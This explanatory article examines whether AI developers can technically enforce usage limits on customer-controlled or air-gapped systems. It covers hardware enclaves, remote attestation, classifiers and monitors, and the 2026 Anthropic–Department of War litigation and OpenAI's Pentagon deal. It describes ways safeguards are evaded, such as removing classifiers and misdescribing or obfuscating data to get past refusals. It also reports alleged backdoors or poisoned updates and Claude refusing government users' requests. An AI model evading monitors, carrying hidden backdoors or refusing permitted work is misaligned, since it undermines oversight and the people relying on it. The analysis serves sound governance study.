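# Can an AI developer enforce usage limits on computers the customer controls?

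## What it means to limit use on someone else's computers

Usage limits on an AI model are the developer's restrictions on how long customers may run it, what they may ask it, and what they may use its answers for. Most commercial models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can enforce a limit technically by blocking a request or closing an account. Some customers want the model on their own machines. Google Cloud, for example, offers its Gemini models on equipment at the customer's premises, with or without an outside connection. The developer's limits then have to work on hardware that someone else owns and can physically open. The question became public in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War clashed over the terms for using Anthropic's Claude models on classified military networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District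 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the usage policy in that dispute, meaning the contract terms on permitted and forbidden uses, as "a purely contractual limit".

### Weights and the boundaries around them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To run the model, a program called an inference server loads the weights into a processor's memory, turns the user's text (the prompt) into numbers, and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications to produce an answer, a fragment of a word at a time. None of this requires the developer's involvement, so anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model on any compatible server for as long as the hardware lasts. They can also alter the model by training it further.

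A developer's safety stack, the safeguards it runs around a model, consists largely of programs separate from the model. A classifier, for instance, scores prompts or answers for forbidden content and may block them. The model's weights work just as well on a server without a classifier.

Engineers use the word "enclave" for two quite different boundaries around a set of weights. In US government usage, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, an enclave is a collection of information systems "under the control of a single authority and security policy". A classified network is one example. A customer enclave is one that the customer controls and the developer cannot enter at will.

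A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor, shielded from the machine's operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine into several virtual ones) can read it (Bicakci, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). Protected memory is often scarce, and according to *Amulet* (2025), most existing methods for ordinary devices load a model into the enclave in portions because a large model does not fit. The enclave on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor, spans the entire chip. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) notes that the machine's central processor then has to be an enclave as well, since the weights and the user's text pass through it in readable form.

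A customer enclave shuts out the developer, while a hardware enclave can shut out the customer, including the administrator of the machine that contains it. Much of the technical work on usage limits consists of placing a hardware enclave inside a customer enclave, so that a small part of the customer's equipment runs under rules the developer sets.

### Hosted, third-party and air-gapped deployment

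In a hosted deployment, the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can inspect and count the prompts and answers that pass through them, change the safeguards quickly, and cut off a customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a typical set of controls for a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, runs automated monitors for suspicious activity, and reserves more permissive access for vetted users.

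On a third-party cloud, another company runs the machines, the developer supplies the model, and the customer sends requests. The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* lists the infrastructure provider among the parties to such a request and notes that, without a hardware enclave, this provider "can read anything in host memory". How much the developer can still observe or switch off depends on the cloud company's set-up. The developer and the customer share an interest in shutting out the cloud company, the developer to protect its weights and the customer to protect its data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, deals with this sort of hardware protection, and Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, names both the weights and the users' data as things to protect.

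That common interest is gone when the system is behind an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. The National Security Archive glossary defines the verb "air gap" as to physically separate or isolate a system from others. The developer would have to enforce limits against the customer, who operates the machines and controls physical access to them. No prompts reach the developer, and new classifiers and cancelled permissions reach the system only if the customer carries them in. A customer can also run a model on its own premises with a network link, in which case what the developer can receive and send depends on what the customer lets through.

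### Five kinds of limit

Contracts for AI models combine restrictions that have little in common technically, so it helps to sort them by what a machine would need to enforce them.

| Limit on | Example of a term | What enforcement by machine requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The model stays on these four servers | A way to keep the weights unreadable everywhere else |
| Duration or quantity of use | The licence ends on 31 March, or after a million requests | A clock or counter that the machine's owner cannot reset |
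| Software that runs with the model | The model runs only with the developer's server and classifier | A check of the loaded software before the weights become readable |
| Content of prompts and answers | No instructions for making nerve agents | A classifier in the path of every request |
| Purpose the answers serve | No use for mass surveillance | Knowledge of what people do with the answers |

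These limits depend on one another. A classifier enforces a limit on content only while the customer cannot remove the classifier, so the limit on content depends on the limit on software. The limit on software depends in turn on the limit on copying, because a customer with a readable copy of the weights can load them into any server it chooses. The customer can also keep using that copy after an expiry date, because an offline licence, a signed permission that a device checks without a network connection, restricts only the device that performs the check.

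*Amulet* notes that developers often store models unencrypted on people's own devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using hardware enclaves to tie licensed weights to a single device, so that the buyer cannot pass them on. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) argues that enclaves secure the place where the model runs but do nothing about a working copy that gets out, a risk it sees in several cases, including deployment on customer-managed infrastructure. It proposes adding a second layer of protection inside the model that makes the model useless to anyone without authorization.

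None of this is settled engineering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists enforcing restrictions on the use of computing hardware as an unsolved problem. It also lists detecting and authorizing "dual-use capability" (abilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends) at the moment a model runs.

### Why purpose is the hardest

A search team looking for a missing hiker could send the request "list every address where the owner of this phone has spent a night", with a file of location records attached. An agency that wants to know which journalists a civil servant has been visiting could send the same request, and the correct answer would be the same. The machine receives only the request and the file, and neither shows which of the two is asking. In OpenAI's example from computer security, "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from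 someone who wants to repair a program or from someone who wants to break into one.

Privacy law faced this difficulty long before AI developers did, because it often allows an organisation to use personal data for some purposes and not for others. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes a definition of when an action is "for" a purpose. It scores each action in each situation by how well the action serves the purpose, and assumes that a person pursuing only that purpose will follow a plan with the highest expected total score, where later scores count for somewhat less. Under this definition, an action is for the purpose if it belongs to such a plan and the plan would do worse without it.

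The paper's main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and forwards the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns. The physician says this was for treatment, but the auditor suspects it was for profit. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, forwarding the record added nothing to the diagnosis, and the auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment. If the X-ray was unclear, the physician could have had either motive, and the auditor "can never be sure" which, because the auditor can observe only behaviour.

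An auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose but cannot confirm one. How useful this is depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule is "only for treatment", ruling out treatment proves a violation. If the rule is "not for surveillance", ruling out surveillance proves that the user complied, but failing to rule it out proves nothing. The restrictions at issue between Anthropic and the Department of War were of the second kind. Such a ban is especially hard to police for a general-purpose model, because almost any request for a summary or a translation could serve a forbidden purpose or many innocent ones.

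Even ruling out a purpose requires knowing the circumstances of the use. The hospital auditor can ask whether the test was relevant to the patient's condition and whether a better option existed. A classifier behind an air gap has only the prompt, perhaps some earlier prompts, and whatever the user chose to explain.

Another approach has the user declare a purpose, which the software checks against a rule. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) checks whether the user may perform the action on the data for the given purpose and whether that purpose can be achieved. But someone has to label the action with the right purpose, and on a customer's machine that would be the customer. Tschantz and colleagues criticize earlier enforcement methods for simply assuming such labels.

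OpenAI responds to this ambiguity by considering the person as well as the request. It gives vetted security researchers more latitude but still requires them to follow its usage policies. This is sensible for a hosted model, but in a customer enclave, the customer decides who gets an account.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The limit on software is easier to enforce, and the general tool for it is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a report of the software it has loaded and another party checks that report. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document that sets out a common vocabulary for attestation, includes a use case very close to this one. A manufacturer wants to protect a machine-learning model on devices its customers have bought, and it counts those customers among the possible attackers. Its service releases the model,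 or the key to decrypt it, only after the device passes attestation.

Suppose a developer called Alder licenses a model to a hospital, which will run it on its own server. The server has a hardware enclave and, for now, a network link. Alder encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the file, which the hospital can store and copy but not run. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls a model package in this state "inert". Alder has also computed a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it approves, an inference server with a built-in classifier. Real fingerprints are much longer, but this example uses 7c3e.

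1. The hospital starts the server. Code fixed in the hardware takes the fingerprint of the first program to load, that program takes the fingerprint of the next, and so on up to the inference server. The result is the measurement. If anybody changes a single character of the software, the measurement comes out completely different. Here it is 7c3e.
2. Alder sends a random number, 58213. The processor puts the measurement and the number into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
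3. Alder makes the three checks that Bicakci lists. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match the approved value, and the random number must be the one Alder has just sent. Otherwise the hospital could present last month's report.
4. All three hold, so Alder sends the decryption key, locked in such a way that only the enclave behind the report can open it. This is key release. The weights become readable inside the enclave and, if the hardware does its job, nowhere else.

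Now a technician at the hospital removes the classifier and restarts the machine. The measurement changes to b09a, so Alder withholds the key. The following week the technician restores the approved software, the measurement returns to 7c3e, and Alder releases the key. A manager then uses the model to decide which nurses to dismiss, which the contract forbids. The checks have all worked as designed, but they don't detect this use.

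Developers can extend the method beyond the server program. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the attestation evidence. The checker can trust that fingerprint because it has already verified the code that produced it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also certifies that a particular model, with particular inputs and standing instructions, produced a particular answer. To reduce overhead, the system computes the fingerprint of the weights once at start-up and uses one hardware report for a whole batch of records.

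A valid report proves that genuine hardware of a known type started with known software and, in more elaborate designs, that this software turned a given input into a given output. It does not show that the software works well. A classifier that misses half of what it should catch can still have a valid report. Bicakci makes the same point about grant applications, where attestation can show that the declared model scored a proposal but not that the score was fair. The report also covers only what happens inside the enclave, so it cannot show how the reader uses the answer afterward.

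An air gap complicates even the part that works, because steps 2 to 4 require exchanging messages. Birkholz and colleagues note that attestation can fail when the checker is unreachable. Either someone carries the messages across by hand, or a checker inside the customer's network makes the decision on a machine that the customer also runs. Revocation notices, which declare that a key or device is no longer trustworthy, are also hard to deliver across the gap.

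### Whom the checker must trust

Alder's confidence depends on other people's work. The root of trust is the key or component that every later check assumes is sound, with no further evidence to confirm it. The chip manufacturer usually makes it and vouches that the signing key never leaves the hardware. Bicakci says the firmware that isolates the enclave and the service that verifies the reports must also be trusted. Bicakci also warns, in a point somewhat relevant when the customer is a state, that a state-level adversary who knows the chip's inner design may be able to forge what an ordinary attacker cannot.

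Somebody must also keep the list of approved fingerprints. Bicakci notes that an organisation under scrutiny has a conflict of interest if it keeps its own list. In the example, Alder keeps the list, which avoids that conflict but leaves the hospital with a program on its own computers that it is not allowed to alter. For this reason, Red Hat argues that attestation has to be mutual. Birkholz and colleagues also observe that the reports may reveal details of the system that produced them, which a customer with a classified network may not want to send to a supplier.

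According to Birkholz and colleagues, physical possession of a machine allows a number of further attacks, so a checker may choose to trust only machines in a secure place, such as its own premises, and not machines that others own. A developer whose model runs in the customer's building does not have that choice. Researchers with physical access have already broken several commercial hardware enclaves.

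## Claude on classified US military networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. That year the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, began using them "in connection with various military operations", according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic gives a model to the Department or to a prime contractor (a company that contracts directly with the government) rather than running it for these users itself. They reach the model through platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. Since March 2025 national security users have had their own versions, called Claude Gov. The fullest public account of the arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern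 District of California decided in August 2026.

The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for its most sensitive categories of unclassified data, and in July the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the usage policy contained the two restrictions that later caused the dispute. The district court found that nobody at the Department had identified a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

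### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's platform partners was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Both bans limit the purposes Claude can be used for, and a machine is least able to enforce that kind of limit. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's decision in a parallel case, includes a description of Claude in an autonomous weapon. The model would identify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met, and launch the strike. But the first two steps could look the same to Claude if an officer were going to review its answer before anyone fired. Whether an officer does so depends on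 how the Department connects Claude to its other systems, which the prompt need not mention.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but they would widen the gap between what AI can do and what the law addresses.

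The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services.

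Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, the Department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

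Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that keeps OpenAI's models in the cloud. On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two statutes, and two days later the chief information officer gave the Department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

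### What Anthropic can do before and after delivery

Most of the public technical evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The declaration divides the life of a deployed model into stages in which Anthropic has very different powers.

| Stage | Anthropic | The Department and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides what the model learns to do and to refuse | Can ask for changes or choose another supplier |
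| Approval | Answers feedback and requests, but neither runs nor supervises the tests | Test the model and can turn it down |
| Use | Cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down | Run the model |
| Replacement | Trains a new model | Test the new model before they approve it |

A deployed model does not learn from the Department's prompts, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Department then test the new model for security and try it on prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with baseline results and with human answers to the same prompts.

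Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour. If an analyst asked Claude Gov to work out from phone records which residents of an American city attended a protest, and the monitor logged a high score, Claude would respond as it would have without the monitor, and Anthropic would not learn of the request. The government's own auditors might be able to use the log to look for violations, but Anthropic cannot use it to enforce its limits.

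On this evidence, the district court found Anthropic "incapable of enforcing" its usage policy by technical means. The finding applies to more than the two contested bans. Because Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, it cannot enforce an end date either, and Claude would have kept working if the Department had ignored its own removal order. The evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model has little bearing on whether the Department or a contractor could read the model's weights and copy them.

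This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that it could not interfere with military systems, and the court did not send an expert to inspect them. But the Department and its contractors run the systems, so they could have produced evidence of any connection to Anthropic or any command that disabled the model. They produced none, and government lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing for an argument of their own. I would not expect the government to leave Anthropic's claim unanswered if its own engineers could refute it.

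Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it has to learn about violations from other people. In one case, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Department took the comment as a challenge to the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designations that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use. Its enforcement of the contract amounted to the executive's comment, which became part of the government's case against the company.

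### The backdoor claim

That case began with a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026 by Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which are concealed ways for a supplier to get into a system or control it after delivery.

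The government did not explain in any of its documents how Anthropic could technically do this. The claim about drift conflicts with the undisputed evidence that a deployed model is static. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, Michael traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. The call would have settled only whether the contract permitted the use, and Claude would have run the same way whether or not anyone answered. A commander could still fairly object to having to phone a supplier during an emergency.

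The government abandoned the backdoor claim in stages. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration a week later, after Anthropic had described its lack of access, Michael dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and wrote that real-time access after deployment was "not DoW's true concern". They also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The district court took this to mean that the Department had singled out Anthropic only because it did not trust the company.

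Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, doubted that officials believed in the danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Anthropic about contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was using it. The scope of the designation raises a similar doubt. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* recounts that the Justice Department told the court that the designation Lin was reviewing would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. A sabotaged model could write sabotaged code, so it is strange that a measure against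 such models did not cover this use, although the Department kept the option of forbidding it by other means.

### The case that needs no backdoor

The government's remaining argument is better than its first one, and doubts about the government's motives do not refute it. It rests on the fact that nobody can read a large model's weights and list everything the model will refuse to do. Testers can only try prompts, and they may not think of the situations that matter most in a war. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted.

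This is true of every supplier's model, but the government could add that Anthropic deliberately and openly trains its values into Claude. It trains the model to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic wrote. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that this training makes Claude respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. An intelligence officer could reasonably wonder whether such a model would refuse a lawful surveillance task, even if nobody at Anthropic intervened. Claude had already refused requests from government users, including some at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model.

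The problem gets worse for the Department over time. AI improves quickly, so a military that kept one approved model to protect it from Anthropic's later decisions would soon fall behind. Each replacement gives Anthropic another chance to shape what the Department depends on, including after a quarrel. Contractors and subcontractors also build Claude into their own products, so the Department may not know everywhere it relies on the model. If a refusal came during an operation, the harm could be done before anyone found a substitute.

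Several of these points have answers. The Department tests each new model before approving it, and Michael's memorandum did not explain why the tests would miss a hidden bias. The Department can also stop buying Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's appeal brief, *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), accepts that the Department may choose its contractors but argues that Hegseth should first have considered narrower procurement measures and operational controls. Lin observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. This weakens the reason for singling out Anthropic, but it also implies that testing may not catch a determined saboteur.

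### The appeals court's ruling

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

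On 25 September 2026 the court ruled two to one for the Department. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that manipulation requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

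The majority then relied on three facts that do not involve remote access: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Katsas concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" a change in Claude's design that would keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

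Anthropic had told the court that it has no backdoor or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a ban to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

Under the majority's reading, a federal agency may treat training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation and exclude the supplier for it, even if the supplier disclosed it from the start. Such training is one of the few technical controls that still work after the model is delivered to a customer's enclave, because the refusals come with the weights.

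Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson read the verb as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking the same designation. Because she found that the statute did not authorize the designation, she did not need to decide whether it violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

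### What the two courts disagree about

A month earlier Lin had struck down the other designation, but the two courts did not disagree about Anthropic's access to Claude after delivery. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has none. The majority in Washington answered Anthropic's denial of a kill switch by turning to the next version of Claude, which suggests they did not think they had found a switch in the current one.

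The courts also agree that Anthropic influences Claude before delivery. Lin described the training that makes Claude follow human values and accepted that a supplier might be able to hide something in an update. The courts disagree about what this influence means in law, and the wording of the statutes matters. Lin applied a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin took that to mean covert acts or hacking, and saw nothing covert in a company openly insisting on its contract terms. The 2018 law uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

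Lin and the majority weighed some of the same events differently. Lin attributed the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to the use of a commercial model for specialist work, a problem Anthropic promptly helped fix. The majority treated refusals to government users as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions can interfere with government work. Both descriptions can be true. The refusals show that training can block a customer's request without any connection to the developer, and the fix shows that a developer willing to help can remove the block. Neither shows that Claude Gov would refuse the two uses in dispute.

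The sharpest factual disagreement is about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the security rationale was a pretext put together after Hegseth had announced the result. The majority in Washington found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. In the passage that Reason reprints, Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Department acted only when the talks failed. The disagreement over motive matters to the free speech question but does not change the technical record.

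Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could not see or stop anything the Department did with Claude. For the same reason, it could not enforce its two bans. A remote switch that could stop mass surveillance could also stop a military operation, so the Department would have had good reason to refuse a model that came with one.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. In the petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and earlier precedents, and that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required. The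 majority had called any error over notice harmless because Anthropic later received the government's documents, replied to them, and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary to define "manipulate" when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

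The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Department may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its contractors from using it in Department work.

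## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The next day it published a description of the deal and some of the contract's wording. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, whereas OpenAI would keep its models in the cloud, behind safeguards it runs itself. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that the Department respects three red lines. Anthropic never claimed a similar ability for Claude Gov, which it cannot monitor or stop after delivery.

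### The red lines and the contract

The red lines forbid using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI lists several protections against these uses. It supplies no models for edge devices, which could include aircraft and drones, according to Fortune (2026). It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, runs and updates the classifiers, and will not hand over a model without safety training. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the Department. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms.

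The clauses OpenAI published are looser than the red lines. They let the Department use the models for "all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had refused. They bar the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. No law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, so the protection depends largely on a Department directive. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

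Hegseth could also rewrite the directive on his own. Amodei made this objection in a memo to Anthropic's staff, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI answers that the contract ties the Department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

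The surveillance clause was also weak. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and OpenAI amended it on 2 March after its employees and the public complained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the hurried first deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought on the open market, such as location records from commercial brokers. Anthropic had cared a great deal about purchased data. According to Amodei, the Pentagon offered near the end of the talks to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk.

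OpenAI added that the Department had promised to keep the service away from its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses it published on 2 March contains that promise. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained it either, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

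### What OpenAI needs inside a classified cloud

"Cloud-only" describes where the computers are, not who controls them. A cloud on a classified network is still a customer enclave if OpenAI needs the government's permission to enter it. A commercial company may own the servers, but that makes little difference to OpenAI's position. If an analyst at a military command sends a request to the model there, many conditions must be met before OpenAI can verify anything about that request.

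To enforce the limits, every request to the model must pass through OpenAI's classifier. If the Department or the cloud company could start a second server with the same weights and no classifier, OpenAI would see only the requests they chose to send through the first. The hardware attestation described earlier can help prove which software ran, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention any such proof.

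The classifier's verdict then has to reach someone who works for OpenAI. The scores from Claude Gov's monitor never reach Anthropic. OpenAI's cleared staff could solve this problem if they are allowed to read the flagged prompts. To see a classified file, a person needs both a security clearance and a recognised reason to see it, and in a military system the Department decides who has such a reason. OpenAI's staff would therefore need permission from the customer they are auditing, which limits their independence. They also have to be able to report what they find, but they cannot describe a classified prompt to a colleague who lacks clearance, even if that colleague decides whether to end the contract.

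OpenAI says it will update its classifiers, and it can do so quickly on its commercial service. On a classified network, every software change may need a security review. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, says that installing even Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". The Department's custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work also took months. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) described that partnership on 2 March, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the product went live on 31 August after months of security testing. Updating an approved classifier should be faster than getting a whole product approved for the first time, but the update could still come too late if users find a way around the old classifier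 and exploit it the next day.

It is unclear whether the safety stack can block a request or only record it. In its announcement, OpenAI refers to verifying, which requires only a record. If the classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has something close to the power that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of holding, the ability to interfere with the military's AI during an operation. It would be odd for the Department to grant OpenAI that power in the same week that it blacklisted Anthropic for supposedly having it. The contract's terms could also conflict, because the Department may use the system for all lawful purposes and OpenAI has full discretion over its safeguards. The published clauses do not settle who prevails when a safeguard blocks a lawful use.

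The parties may not have settled the terms of the safeguards when the announcement appeared. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said that the terms "are still being negotiated". A three-month implementation period was supposed to deal with open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. So when OpenAI said on 28 February what its architecture "will enable", the design was still under discussion.

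### What a classifier could catch

Amodei's memo contains the best-known technical criticism of the deal. Amodei wrote that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether the people in the data consented to its use. A user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. Amodei guessed that such safeguards in military use are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the contract to OpenAI, and Amodei soon apologised for the memo, which also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", as Fortune (2026) reported. The technical argument does not depend on Amodei's fairness, though, and it applies to some of the red lines more than others.

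A surveillance analyst might upload a table of phone locations and ask which phones were near a certain address on three particular evenings. A classifier could catch a careless user by detecting that the coordinates lie in Ohio, or that the names and numbers look American. It would have much more trouble if someone had replaced the names with code numbers and the coordinates with distances. It would also flag the security officer of an Ohio air base who is looking for an intruder. The word "intentionally" in the amended clause makes the task harder, because the user's intention is not in the prompt. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called that qualifier "the get out of jail free card". Lawyers and OpenAI employees also worried that the government could collect Americans' data "incidentally" and stay within the contract.

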